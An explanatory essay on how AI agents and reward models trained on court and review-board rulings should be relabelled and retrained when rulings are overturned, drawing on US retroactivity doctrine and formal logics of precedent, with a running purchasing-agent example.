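# How AI agents trained on past rulings should be updated when those rulings are overturned or the standards change

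## How a ruling becomes a training label, and what happens when it is overturned

Courts, professional review boards and the moderation teams of online platforms all decide whether something a person or company did broke a norm. Developers of AI systems use records of these decisions as training data, so that a model can predict how a new case would be decided or keep its own conduct within the norms. Later, a higher court may overrule a precedent or a platform may rewrite its policy, so that an old case now has a different right answer. A model trained on the old answer does not change until somebody updates it.

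A ruling is a decision by a court, board or moderator about particular conduct, and the standard is the rule, doctrine or policy behind it. A ruling becomes a label when somebody records it as the right answer in data for training or testing a model. A label is stale if the same conduct would no longer get that label under the current standard.

### Why an agent would learn from rulings

One theoretical case for learning from rulings comes from *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012), which asks how a group without police can deter wrongful behaviour. In its model, a seller sometimes gets a chance to cut costs at the expense of one of two buyers, and a boycott deters this only if both buyers join. Joining costs money, and the buyers have different, private ideas of what counts as cheating. A third party with no power to punish can solve the problem by publicly classifying conduct as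 wrongful or not wrongful, because both buyers can then boycott on the same grounds.

Such a body is a classification institution, meaning that its rulings settle what counts as a violation for a community that accepts them. Courts, merchant guilds and councils of elders are all examples. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes the output of a classification institution as common knowledge that a behaviour is either "punishable" or "not punishable". Sarkar and colleagues also built agents that learn which of several institutions a group follows.

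The arrangement needs stability, since buyers who cannot predict next year's classifications have little reason to join this year's boycott, but the classifications can still change. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that an institution able to state its scheme gives a group the means to change behaviour deliberately. An essay on AI agents in democracies, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, mentions seat belts and the duty to serve customers of all races. The law once required neither, then required both, and people adjusted. These institutions exist partly to make such reversals, so an agent needs to follow the reversals as well as learn the rulings.

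*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that writing a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. Suppose a worker is hired to carry boxes across a room under a contract that does not mention vases. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, because she can predict how other people, and if necessary a court, would treat a broken vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes drives straight into it. Adding a penalty for breakage helps, but it stops helping if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment and nobody cares about the vase, or if the vase is sacred to the patients who need the equipment. People deal with gaps in contracts by turning to outside institutions.

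Even a rule that states a number doesn't decide every case. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) points out that whether a driver broke a speed limit can depend on visibility and on whether children were nearby. Law still has recognised sources and a procedure for settling disputes about them, which lists of moral principles lack. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) makes this part of its argument, and one of its suggestions is that an agent should judge a planned action by predicting how a court would rule on it.

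An agent might instead learn norms by watching people, but so far this works poorly. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer agent into a group whose members shared their reasoning only with those who followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol. Remembering earlier rounds was not enough to learn the rule, even with a frontier model. Agents did better with added components for inferring norms, but the ones that followed the rule best also copied more of the group's meaningless habits. In *NormGym* (2026), the strongest model tested, Opus 5, both finished its task and followed an unknown norm 55.3% of the time on familiar layouts. A ruling removes some of this guesswork because it ties the verdict to specific conduct.

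The Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes the idea furthest, proposing public bodies that would turn the judgments of citizen panels, experts or juries into training datasets, reward models (explained below) and a live service that agents can query. The essay's main argument is that static values cannot keep up with a changing society. Yet a dataset or a reward model reflects the rulings as they stood when it was issued, and only the live service keeps up with the institution's later rulings without further work by the developer.

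### The purchasing agent

Suppose a retailers' association runs a review board. A supplier offers one member's purchasing agent 2% off an invoice for paying within ten days instead of sixty, and the agent accepts without asking its principal, the retailer it acts for. The retailer had other plans for the cash and complains. In March the board rules that a purchasing agent may accept a supplier's early-payment discount without asking.

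In April the company that develops the agent turns the ruling into training data. The input describes the offer and what the agent did, and the label is "permitted". Staff add variants with other suppliers and percentages so that the model learns the principle rather than the details of one invoice.

In May the company trains a new version of the model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. For each example in the dataset, training software compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to make the labelled answer more probable. The trained model then outputs "permitted" for discounts that no board has considered, as the company intended. The drawback is that the March ruling's influence is spread across weights that also encode a great deal else, so no single weight contains the ruling.

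The ruling may also enter by another door. Many developers train a reward model, a second model that scores behaviour, and then train the agent to earn high scores. As *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) sets out, the usual data are pairs of responses to the same situation *x*, one preferred (*y_w*) and one rejected (*y_l*). The reward model *R* learns scores that fit

P(*y_w* preferred to *y_l*) = σ(*R*(*x*, *y_w*) − *R*(*x*, *y_l*)),

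where σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. If staff mark "accepts the discount" as better than "stops to ask", training widens the gap between the two scores. Something has already gone slightly wrong here. The board held only that the agent *may* accept. A pair with a winner and a loser has no room for "either is fine", so a permission has become a preference.

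In September the board reverses itself. Early payment commits the principal's cash, it now holds, and an agent must ask first. Someone at the company changes "permitted" to "violation" in the dataset, which takes a minute. The deployed model is still the one from May. In October another supplier offers 2% off, and the agent accepts. (Whether a purchase it made in June has also become a violation depends on legal rules about past conduct.)

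### Corrections, overrulings and exceptions

The September decision could have come about in different ways, and the right repair depends on which.

Suppose the board discovers that its March file contained the wrong contract, and that the real one required the retailer's approval for any change in payment dates. The label was then wrong from the day it was written, so changing it is a correction. The developer should replace the label everywhere, including in test sets, recalculate past accuracy figures, and check what else came from the same file. The old answer was never right for any period, so the developer should keep it only as a record of the mistake.

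In this example, the board looked at the same facts and changed its mind about the standard. That is an overruling, and a platform's policy revision works the same way. The label "permitted" was right in March but is wrong now. Overwriting it destroys information that an auditor of the June purchase may need. It is better to keep both labels with their dates, prevent the earlier one from influencing new decisions, and then look for other rulings that had the same basis, perhaps one on bulk discounts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a similar process for content moderation. When a policy changes, experts relabel an existing reference set under the new guidelines, so each item has both an old-policy label and a new-policy label. The team can see which items' labels changed, and it tests its enforcement systems against only the new labels. *Measuring the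 Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports a related practice of keeping numbered versions of policies and prompts, and periodically adding new labels to old material so that figures from different periods remain comparable.

Or the board might have held in September that an agent must ask only when the early payment exceeds $50,000. This adds an exception to the March ruling, which still applies to smaller payments, so most old labels should stay. The dataset needs new examples above and below $50,000, and possibly facts the old records left out, such as the invoice size. Relabelling every discount as a violation would train the agent to interrupt the retailer over small discounts, such as 2% off a box of printer paper.

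A bare verdict does not reveal which of these has happened. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, study the same ambiguity in household robots. A robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and the person says "Not there." The person may be objecting to the laptop or to the edge. If the laptop is then moved, the original spot is acceptable under the first reading but not the second. Zhang and colleagues use "reach" to mean the range of situations a correction should govern. Their system reuses a remembered verdict when the situation is nearly identical. Otherwise it weighs memory against candidate rules, according to how well each predicted earlier feedback. In simulation this beat memory alone, but reliable adjustment to requirements that change without announcement remained unsolved. A review board can give reasons for its verdict, but a label that contains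 only the word "violation" omits them, so it helps to record the kind of change and its scope next to the new label.

### Where the old ruling persists

Changing the dataset leaves several other copies of the March ruling in place, or at least several traces of it.

The model's weights keep their May values until someone retrains the model or alters them in some other way. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a moderation model that reads the policy as a document, notes that policies have historically changed faster than trained systems were updated, because each change meant collecting new data and retraining.

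The reward model is easier to overlook. If the company retrains the agent but scores it with the reward model from May, the scores push the agent back towards accepting discounts. Ordinary quality checks may not catch this. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a random 10% of training pairs lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between scores for preferred and rejected responses halved only when about 16% of labels were corrupted for one model and 33% for another. Unlike these random swaps, an overruling flips the correct labels for a small cluster of related cases, and a reward model could get every one of them wrong with hardly any change in its overall accuracy.

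Adding new batches of data does not obviously fix the problem either. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, reports that reward models improved on each new batch and that old and new labels stayed compatible. It attributes this to annotation guidelines that the team deliberately kept almost constant, a condition that no longer holds when a ruling is overturned.

Databases of banned items are simpler. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites registries of known child abuse images, which store a digital fingerprint of each file for platforms to check against. An operator can add or delete an entry immediately, but a platform using an older copy of the registry will miss the change. If the purchasing agent checks offers against a list of forbidden contract terms, early-payment discounts will pass until somebody adds them to the list.

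An overturned ruling can also reach the model through retrieval, which means fetching documents or past cases at the moment of decision and giving them to the model. The March ruling is still in the archive and matches a search for "early-payment discount". It may match better than the September decision if that one is short and refers to the earlier case by number.

Finally, an agent with its own memory may have saved a note in April that discounts need no approval. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often such notes mislead, using facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. When the store held both old and new versions, plain similarity search ranked an outdated one first for 53% of queries. Sorting the top matches by date raised the share of queries with the current version first to 92.5%. But the old version nearly always stayed in the top five, and one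 of the two models that read the sorted results answered worse than it had with the unsorted search. The benchmark tested facts about the world rather than rulings, but the mechanism does not depend on that difference.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how assistants handle users' outdated preferences, fails an answer that treats the old preference as still active or gives it equal weight. It allows a brief mention of the old preference to explain why the newer one governs. This rule is sensible for rulings too, so an agent that cites the March ruling as overruled should pass.

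### Labels that depend on the date

Rulings give non-stationary labels, meaning that the correct answer for the same input depends on the date. In most introductory examples of machine learning, such as labeling photographs of cats, the correct label never changes. *Case as Judge* (2026) builds this dependence on time into its definition of content moderation. Every label belongs to the policy in force at a time *t*, and the next policy may add new labels, shift the boundary of existing ones, or send the same content to a different outcome. The 2% discount is an example of the last kind of change. Learning theorists study the general problem as concept drift and use mathematics to measure the value of old data.

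For anyone who maintains a model trained on rulings, four questions follow from a reversal.

1. Which labels change? The discount ruling does, but the ruling on bulk discounts may or may not, and conduct from before September may need different treatment from conduct after it.
2. What does it cost to relabel, in experts' time and in retraining, and what does it cost to go on using stale labels in the meantime?
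3. By what method can the developer get the old answer out? The candidates include retraining, unlearning (changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data), and keeping rulings outside the weights in a case library, an editable store that the model consults for each decision.
4. Could the old standard stay in force anyway? If thousands of purchasing agents go on accepting discounts, suppliers will come to expect it, and a later board may take the practice for the norm. This is the risk of lock-in: a superseded standard persists because automated systems keep applying or spreading it.

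## When a new ruling governs past conduct

In August, the purchasing agent accepted another early-payment discount without asking. The supplier offered 2% off a $40,000 invoice, so the retailer saved $800 but paid the remaining $39,200 fifty days early. The board's March ruling permitted this, but its September reversal forbids it. The dataset's maintainer now has to decide how to label the August example, and it isn't obvious that the current rule should determine the label.

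Courts face the same question whenever they overrule a precedent. An overruling is retroactive if it applies to conduct before the change, and prospective if it applies only to conduct afterwards. US courts have tried several positions between the two, and settled on one that depends less on when the conduct happened than on whether the case about it is still open.

### Open cases and closed cases

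The modern US debate over whether new rulings govern past conduct began with a Louisiana burglary case. Police arrested a man named Linkletter, took his keys, and searched his home and business without a warrant. A state court convicted him in 1959. At the time, a 1949 precedent, *Wolf v. Colorado*, let state courts admit illegally seized evidence. The Supreme Court abandoned that position in *Mapp v. Ohio* in 1961, and Linkletter asked to benefit from the change.

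In *Linkletter v. Walker* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Linkletter. The majority held that the Constitution neither requires nor forbids retroactive effect, so judges must weigh the purpose of the new rule, how far people relied on the old one, and how reopening old cases would affect the courts. The purpose of *Mapp* was to deter illegal searches, and applying it retroactively could not deter searches that had already happened. The states had relied on *Wolf* in thousands of cases. New hearings would have depended on evidence that police had long since lost or destroyed.

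A dataset that labeled every search by the standard in force on the day of the search would get *Mapp* itself wrong, because the Court applied its new rule to a search that took place before the rule existed. The Court did not apply that rule to the search of Linkletter's premises, even though police carried it out after the search in *Mapp*. When Linkletter pointed this out, the Court replied that only the date of its judgment in *Mapp* counted.

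Over the next two decades, the three-factor test produced cutoffs that depended on different dates. In *Williams v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that its new limits on searches during an arrest applied only to searches made after the decision announcing them. The duty from *Miranda v. Arizona* to warn suspects of their rights before questioning applied only to trials that began after that decision.

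In *Griffith v. Kentucky* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court dropped the test for cases still on appeal. The same Kentucky prosecutor had removed Black jurors from the trials of James Batson and Randall Griffith, about three months apart. The Court happened to take Batson's case, and its ruling made such removals easier to challenge while Griffith's petition was pending. In Griffith's case, it then held that a new rule for criminal prosecutions applies to every case that is not yet final, even if the rule breaks sharply with the past. A case is final once a court has entered a conviction, no appeal remains, and the time for petitioning the Supreme Court has run out or the Court has refused the petition.

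*Cruel Timing*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, notes that federal courts disagree about whether *Griffith* covers new federal rules that do not come from the Constitution.

Closed cases, by contrast, usually stay under the old law. An Illinois prosecutor used all ten of his peremptory challenges (rejections of a juror that normally need no reason) to remove Black jurors from the trial of a man named Teague. Teague's conviction became final two and a half years before Batson won. In *Teague v. Lane* (1989), four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court set out what became the general rule that when a prisoner attacks a final conviction, courts apply the law as it stood when the conviction became final. The justices allowed exceptions for new rules that bar criminal punishment for some conduct and for "watershed" procedures, without which an accurate conviction is much less likely.

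Prosecutors did much the same thing to Griffith and to Teague, but only Griffith could use the new rule, because his case was still open. A model given only a description of the jury selection cannot learn to tell these outcomes apart, because the description doesn't include whether the case was still open.

The watershed exception never let anyone in. In 2020 the Court required unanimous juries for serious crimes. Thedrick Edwards was by then serving life in Louisiana on a 10–2 verdict, and his appeals had run out. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021) denied him the benefit of the new rule and abolished the exception, which no rule had satisfied in 32 years. The ABA Journal's *Requirement for jury unanimity in serious cases isn't retroactive, Supreme Court rules* cites an estimate that the decision affected as many as 1,500 Louisiana prisoners. Justice Kagan's dissent, which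 the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS eliminates "watershed rule" exception to retroactivity doctrine* (2021) excerpts, contrasts Edwards with Evangelisto Ramos, who won the 2020 case and escaped the same fate. The exception for conduct that the law may no longer punish survives. (YouTube did something comparable when it offered a way back to creators it had banned under policies it later dropped.)

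Civil cases follow *Griffith* more than *Linkletter*. In *Harper v. Virginia Department of Taxation* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court held that once it applies a rule of federal law to the parties before it, the rule governs every case still open on direct review, whether the events came before or after the decision announcing the rule. Virginia had taxed federal pensions more heavily than state pensions, and after the Court held such taxes unlawful in a Michigan case, federal retirees sought refunds for earlier years. By one estimate, refunds across all the affected states would have cost more than $2 billion.

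The criminal cases so far all concern new rules that help defendants, but a new ruling can also turn conduct that looked lawful into a crime. In 1960 two Black students sat down in the restaurant section of a drugstore in Columbia, South Carolina, and refused to leave. The state's trespass statute prohibited *entering* premises after notice not to, and they had received no notice before entering. South Carolina's highest court read the statute to cover staying as well, and upheld their convictions. In *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964) the Supreme Court reversed, because judges deny people fair warning when they broaden a criminal statute unforeseeably and apply the broader version to earlier conduct. Whether a new criminal ruling governs past conduct therefore depends on whether it helps or hurts the defendant, as well as on its date.

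### The arguments on each side

The oldest argument for retroactivity is that judges do not make law. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that a court's duty was not to "pronounce a new law, but to maintain and expound the old one." On this view, *Wolf* misstated the law and *Mapp* stated it correctly, so every overruling would correct a label that had always been wrong. Justice Gorsuch defended a related view in 2024, arguing that past decisions are only evidence of what the law is.

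John Austin, the nineteenth-century legal philosopher, held that judges do make law, in the gaps that statutes and precedents leave. On this view, an overruled decision was a mistake, but it was also a fact that people lived under until it was overruled. *Linkletter* illustrates this with a case about railroad bonds. Iowa's highest court had repeatedly held that the legislature could authorise cities to issue them, and Dubuque did. The Iowa court then overruled those decisions. In 1863 the US Supreme Court made Dubuque pay its bondholders anyway, because they had bought the bonds under the earlier decisions.

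Austin's view fits the review board better, since it would be odd to tell the retailer that the March ruling had never existed. But retroactivity does not depend on Blackstone being right. The majority in *Griffith* relied mainly on fairness between litigants. The Supreme Court can hear only a few of the cases that raise a given objection. If a new rule helps only the person whose case the Court chose, everyone else with the same objection loses just because the Court didn't choose theirs.

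Justice White, dissenting, thought the majority had only replaced one source of chance with another. Appeals proceed at different speeds, so when two people commit the same crime on the same day, a new ruling can help one and not the other. He compared the rule to one that helps only defendants whose surnames begin with S. The criticism is fair, but it overlooks the reasons for treating any case as closed. Justice Harlan, whose views the *Teague* opinion adopted, wrote that nobody gains from a judgment under which a man shall "tentatively go to jail today" and litigate the point again tomorrow. The line has to be drawn somewhere, and it is at least easy to tell whether a case is closed.

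A purely prospective overruling gives parties little incentive to challenge a bad precedent, because the party who argued for the change still loses under the old rule. For example, a retailer could pay lawyers to overturn a rule on discounts and still have its own past discounts judged under that rule. Applying the new rule to that retailer alone restores the incentive but brings back the unfairness that troubled the majority in *Griffith*. Justice O'Connor's dissent in *Harper* distinguishes "pure" prospectivity, which leaves even the party that won the change under the old rule, from "selective" prospectivity, which applies the new rule to only some earlier events. She maintained that no U.S. Supreme Court decision had ruled out the pure kind.

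Other countries have balanced these arguments differently. *Linkletter v Walker*, an entry in a British digest of cases, records that the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, cited the American decision of that name in *National Westminster Bank v Spectrum Plus* (2005). The bank claimed first call on the unpaid invoices of an insolvent company. Its contract followed a form that a High Court judge had approved in 1979 and lenders had used ever since. The Lords overruled the 1979 decision and applied the new rule to the bank despite 26 years of reliance, though several judges left room for prospective overruling in exceptional cases.

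India's Supreme Court found such a case in *Golak Nath v. State of Punjab* (1967). It held that Parliament could not amend the constitution to take away fundamental rights, but only from then on. Earlier amendments stayed valid, since much of the country's land redistribution rested on them, and the landowners who had brought the case lost it. (The court abandoned this limit on Parliament in 1973.)

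### From legal rules to dataset instructions

None of these doctrines binds a retailers' association, which can write its own rule about past conduct, but they show the options. Legal theorists call ending a norm from now on "abrogation" and also wiping out its past effects "annulment". Most of the decisions above fall somewhere between these two extremes.

| Legal rule | What to do with the old label | The August discount |
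|---|---|---|
| The new rule reaches every open case (*Griffith*, *Harper*) | Change it if the case is open or nobody has brought one yet; otherwise keep it with an end date | "Violation", unless the board closed the case before September |
| Closed cases keep the old procedure (*Teague*, *Edwards*) | Keep it with an end date | "Permitted", if the board closed the case in August |
| The law may no longer punish the conduct (exception in *Teague*) | Replace it, even in closed cases | Not relevant, because the September decision widens the prohibition |
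| Judges widen a crime unforeseeably (*Bouie*) | Keep it for penalties on earlier conduct; use the new label from the change onwards | No penalty, if nobody could have foreseen the reversal |
| The overruling is purely prospective (*Golak Nath*) | Keep every earlier label with an end date, including the one in the case that changed the rule | "Permitted" |
| Only the method falls and the results stand (*Loper Bright*, below) | Keep it in force and mark its basis as overruled | "Permitted", if the board had rejected only its March reasoning |

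Suppose the association adopts the approach of *Harper*. If the retailer complained about the August payment and the board dismissed the complaint on August 28, the label stays "permitted". The label becomes "violation" if the complaint was still pending in September, or if the retailer first complains in November and the board's deadline for complaints has not passed. Because the agent's conduct is the same in all three cases, a developer who trains a model to predict the board's decisions has to record when the case closed as well as when the conduct took place.

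Sometimes there is no right label yet. In 1981 the Supreme Court restricted police questioning of suspects who had asked for a lawyer. Several lower courts applied the restriction to final convictions before the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that it did not cover them. By then some prisoners had benefited, while others with the same claim never did. A dataset covering those three years would need a value for "unsettled", and it is sensible to leave such examples out of training until the question is settled. The *Teague* opinion recommends that courts decide how far back a new rule reaches when they announce it. The board could do that in one sentence of its September decision, so that downstream developers wouldn't have to guess.

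### *Loper Bright*: the method falls and the results stand

An automated process that finds every ruling citing an overruled precedent and marks its label as stale will get some labels wrong, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) shows.

The overturned precedent was *Chevron* (1984), a case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act regulates each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to count a whole plant as one source instead of counting every smokestack. The Supreme Court upheld this reading and set out a two-step test for judging an agency's interpretation of a statute. Judges followed the statute if it was clear, and if it was ambiguous they accepted any reasonable reading the agency offered. Courts used the test for forty years, until the Supreme Court rejected the second step in *Loper Bright* and told judges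 to find the best reading of a statute themselves.

In the same opinion, the Court left in place the results of earlier cases decided under *Chevron*. Holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, including the one about smokestacks, keep their ordinary force as precedent, and reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overrule them. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the government listed seventy Supreme Court cases that had relied on the test, and agencies lost roughly a quarter to a third of them. A script that marked all seventy labels as stale, or flipped them, would damage many that are still correct.

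What survives is less clear. Nash (2025), in *Chevron Stare Decisis in a Post-Loper Bright World*, points out that "lawful" meant two things under *Chevron*. A judge who upheld an agency at the first step had found that the statute clearly supported it, and would reach the same result today, but a judge who upheld it at the second step had found only that its reading was one reasonable option. *Chevron* expected agencies to reconsider such readings over time. If the old case now ties the agency to the reading it happened to defend, the case binds the agency more tightly than it did before *Chevron* was overruled. If the agency stays free to choose, part of *Chevron* survives for some statutes but not others. Nash identifies three versions of that freedom, in which the agency might choose among all reasonable readings, between the upheld reading and the best one, or anywhere in the range between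 those two.

The same problem occurred when the reward model turned the March ruling's "may accept" into "should accept". The label "lawful" alone does not distinguish a required reading from a permitted one, and after *Loper Bright* that difference affects what an agency may do next.

Lower courts have so far given different answers. According to a post on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit treats the specific interpretation it once upheld as settled. The Harvard essay reports that the First, Second, Ninth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits give their own *Chevron*-era precedents extra protection to varying degrees, while the Fifth and D.C. Circuits have declined to. The same kind of old label can therefore be more open to challenge in the D.C. Circuit than in the Ninth.

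In 1995 the Supreme Court upheld a broad definition of "harm" to endangered species under *Chevron*. E&E News' *Chevron's demise could snarl Trump environmental agenda* describes a federal proposal to drop that definition on the ground that it does "not match the single, best meaning of the statute." Environmental lawyers reply that *Loper Bright* protects the definition. Both sides accept that *Chevron* has been overruled, but they disagree about how far the 1995 ruling still binds anyone.

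When a board rejects the reasoning behind a ruling but keeps the result, the developer should keep the label, record that the reasoning was rejected, and stop using that reasoning to label new situations. Suppose the board had announced in September that its March ruling permitting early-payment discounts had simply deferred to a suppliers' handbook, that it would not defer to handbooks again, and that the March result stood. Early-payment discounts would stay "permitted", but an answer about another kind of discount that the developer had inferred from the handbook would lose its support.

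### Guiding conduct and judging it

A developer might object that an agent deciding what to do needs very little of this. In October the purchasing agent can no longer act in August, so it needs the standard in force in October, whatever the board decides about the past. Only a model that judges or penalises past conduct needs the standard that governed on the earlier date. The workshop proceedings that Lawfare published similarly distinguish designing agents to refuse illegal acts beforehand from holding somebody liable afterwards.

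A tax case discussed in *Linkletter* shows how well this separation can work. In 1946 the Supreme Court had held that embezzled money was not taxable income. A man named James later embezzled money, left it off his tax returns, and faced prison when his case reached the Court in 1961. Three justices voted to overrule the 1946 decision and to reverse his conviction, since he could not have *willfully* broken a rule that did not exist under the Court's own precedent. Future embezzlers were on notice that the money was taxable, while James's conduct was still judged by the old standard.

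As a default, then, a dataset should hold one answer for guiding and another for judging. But the argument needs some repairs.

The phrase "the standard that governed on that date" leaves out whether a later ruling applies retroactively. The March ruling was in force in August, but under *Harper* the September decision governs the August payment if the case is still open. Some benchmarks use dated legal questions to test whether a model can pick the standard for a stated date. A judging model also needs to know which retroactivity rule the institution follows and whether the case has closed.

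An agent choosing its next action must also consider retroactivity, because somebody may later judge that action by a rule that does not exist yet. Warnings often precede a reversal. Seven years before *Mapp*, a justice who felt bound by *Wolf* wrote that he hoped for its extinction. If the board had announced in July that it would reconsider the March ruling, a prudent agent would have asked the retailer before accepting the August discount, since asking takes one message. Published signs of an impending change seem like enough reason to take an easy precaution. A hunch about the board's mood is not enough, because an agent that drops a ruling whenever it predicts a reversal is no longer following rulings.

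A reward model judges past conduct, but its scores only affect what the next version of the agent does. It should therefore score the August transcript by the September standard, not the one in force in August. An auditor's model that reads the same transcript to decide on a penalty may have to use the March standard. The right standard depends on how the verdict will be used, and a developer who labels transcripts by date alone will keep training the agent to accept discounts.

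Long-running conduct is harder because there may be no single date to look up. Suppose the agent had signed a one-year agreement in August to pay every monthly invoice within ten days in return for the 2%. By the September decision, it has made one payment and eleven remain. Signing was permitted, but the October payment might count either as a new act, which now needs approval, or as the performance of a promise that was valid when made. The supplier, like Dubuque's bondholders, may have relied on that promise in its plans, and stopping could put the retailer in breach. The dataset should split the agreement into dated acts, with "permitted" for the signing and the first payment (subject to whatever the board decides about open cases) and "ask first" for each payment due after the change. The agent should then tell the retailer about the agreement before the October payment is due, and let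 the retailer choose between paying early, renegotiating and asking the board for a transition period.

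## Formal models of how one reversal affects other rulings

Reversing one ruling can weaken others that relied on it. If the board permitted bulk discounts in May because it had permitted early-payment discounts in March, its September reversal of the March ruling might undermine the May ruling too. A reversal can also turn out to be invalid, which puts every ruling that relied on it in doubt. Logicians who study law have defined these relations precisely enough for a program to compute them, if someone supplies the links between cases.

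### When one case overrules another

Past cases sometimes conflict, but earlier logical models of precedent, such as John Horty's, assumed that they never do. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example about trade secrets. One company protected its secret but also told outsiders about it, and it won its lawsuit. A second company protected its secret and told nobody, and its rival obtained the secret by deception, but the company lost. A third company now sues. It protected its secret and told outsiders about it, and its rival also used deception. Its case is stronger than the first company's and weaker than the second's, so under the two rulings it should both win and lose.

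To resolve such conflicts, a model needs to know when each case was decided and by which court. The basic definitions come from Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*. Write *f*(*s*) for the outcome of case *s* (1 or 0, depending on who won), *c*(*s*) for its court, and *p* < *s* if *p* came strictly earlier. With the notation slightly simplified, they are:

| Term | In words | In symbols |
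|---|---|---|
| *p* is a supporting precedent for *s* | *p* is relevant to *s*, came earlier and had outcome *o* | Π(*p*, *s*, *o*): Relevant(*p*, *s*), *p* < *s* and *f*(*p*) = *o* |
| *p* is a binding precedent for *s* | In addition, the court in *p* has authority over the court in *s* | β(*p*, *s*, *o*): Π(*p*, *s*, *o*) and Binds(*c*(*p*), *c*(*s*)) |
| *s* overrules *p* | *s* goes the other way, and its court has the power to do that | O(*s*, *p*): Π(*p*, *s*, *o*), *f*(*s*) = 1 − *o* and Power(*c*(*s*), *c*(*p*)) |
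| *s* is per incuriam (in disregard of binding authority) | *s* goes against a top-ranking precedent, and no top-ranking precedent of the same date or later supports it | Incuriam(*s*): some *p* in T(*s*) has *f*(*p*) ≠ *f*(*s*), and no *q* in T(*s*) with *p* ≤ *q* has *f*(*q*) = *f*(*s*) |

A court can overrule a lower court, and can overrule itself if it is free to depart from its own decisions. T(*s*) contains the highest-ranking precedents that still bound the court when it decided *s*. It leaves out the court's own earlier decisions if those were per incuriam, so the definition is recursive. To find out whether *s* ignored valid authority, a program has to check that authority, then the cases it should have followed, and so on back to a case with no binding precedents.

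In the 2024 version, a ruling can overrule an earlier one even if it was per incuriam. The 2025 version treats O(*s*, *p*) as only a potential overruling and adds a condition:

Overruled(*p*) if and only if some *s* has O(*s*, *p*) and not Incuriam(*s*).

If binding precedents still conflict after all this, the most recent decision of the highest court prevails. Di Florio and colleagues allow cases from the same day or week to count as simultaneous, because the judges in one case could not have read the decision in the other. Two simultaneous decisions from the top court can therefore leave both outcomes open, and a dataset should mark such a case "unsettled".

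### Four rulings in a chain

In a variation on the purchasing agent's example, the retailers' association has a council at the top, an appeals panel below it and the review board at the bottom. Each body must follow the ones above it, and the panel and the board must also follow their own earlier decisions.

- A: In March the board permits an agent to accept an early-payment discount without asking.
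- B: In September the panel finds a violation in another case with the same facts.
- C: In November the board follows the panel and finds a violation in a third such case.
- D: In January somebody comes across a two-year-old decision in which the council permitted exactly this. Nobody had mentioned it to the panel.

Until January, the panel's decision B overrules the board's decision A, because the panel outranks the board. When the council's earlier decision D is found, B turns out to be per incuriam, because D bound the panel and no decision of equal rank supported the opposite answer. Under the 2025 definition, B therefore never overruled A, and A binds the board again. C also loses its authority, because in C the board followed the panel when the council had already decided otherwise.

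| Ruling | Verdict | Before D turns up | After D turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permitted | Overruled; label stale | Binding again; label current |
| B | Violation | Binding; label current | Per incuriam; label stale |
| C | Violation | Binding; label current | Per incuriam; label stale |
| D | Permitted | Missing from the dataset | Binding; label current |

The board is still formally bound by B, because Di Florio and colleagues assume that a lower court must follow a higher court's decision even if it was per incuriam, as English judges held in *Cassell v Broome*. The verdict on the next discount is "permitted" only because the council outranks the panel. Under the 2024 definitions, A would stay overruled, though D would produce the same verdict in the next case.

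If C had concerned a bulk discount, which the council's old decision did not cover, the board would have had to follow the panel because no higher decision applied. C would then not be per incuriam, and its label would stay "violation" until the panel or the council reconsidered.

It also matters that D is old. If the council had first considered the question in January and permitted the discount, B would have been a valid ruling that the council later overruled. Being overruled does not make B per incuriam, so A would not revive. Early-payment discounts would be permitted again, but on the authority of D, and a case covered by A but not by D might have no binding precedent.

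### What happens to conclusions already drawn

People have usually acted on a rule by the time it is removed. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2008) compares abrogation, which leaves a removed rule's past effects in place, with annulment, which undoes them. It models both in defeasible logic, where a conclusion can be withdrawn in light of new information. In this logic, a rule written X ⇒ Y supports Y whenever X holds, unless an opposing rule applies and is not weaker.

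Their main worked example has four rules, which fit the purchasing agent as follows:

1. The agent accepted an early-payment discount ⇒ the purchase was authorised. (This is the March ruling.)
2. The purchase was authorised, and the goods arrived on time ⇒ the supplier is in good standing.
3. The supplier is in good standing ⇒ the supplier may bid for the next contract.
4. The supplier passed an audit ⇒ the supplier may bid for the next contract.

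Suppose the agent accepted the discount, the goods arrived on time and the supplier passed its audit. If the association abrogates rule 1, the rule authorises no further purchases, but the conclusions already drawn still hold. This purchase was authorised, and the supplier is in good standing and may bid. If the association annuls rule 1, the purchase loses its authorisation and the supplier loses its good standing as a result. The supplier may still bid, because the audit independently supports that right.

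To compute this, Governatori and Rotolo collect everything that might depend on the annulled conclusion *b*:

Dep(*b*) = {*b*} ∪ {every conclusion of a rule with a premise in Dep(*b*)}.

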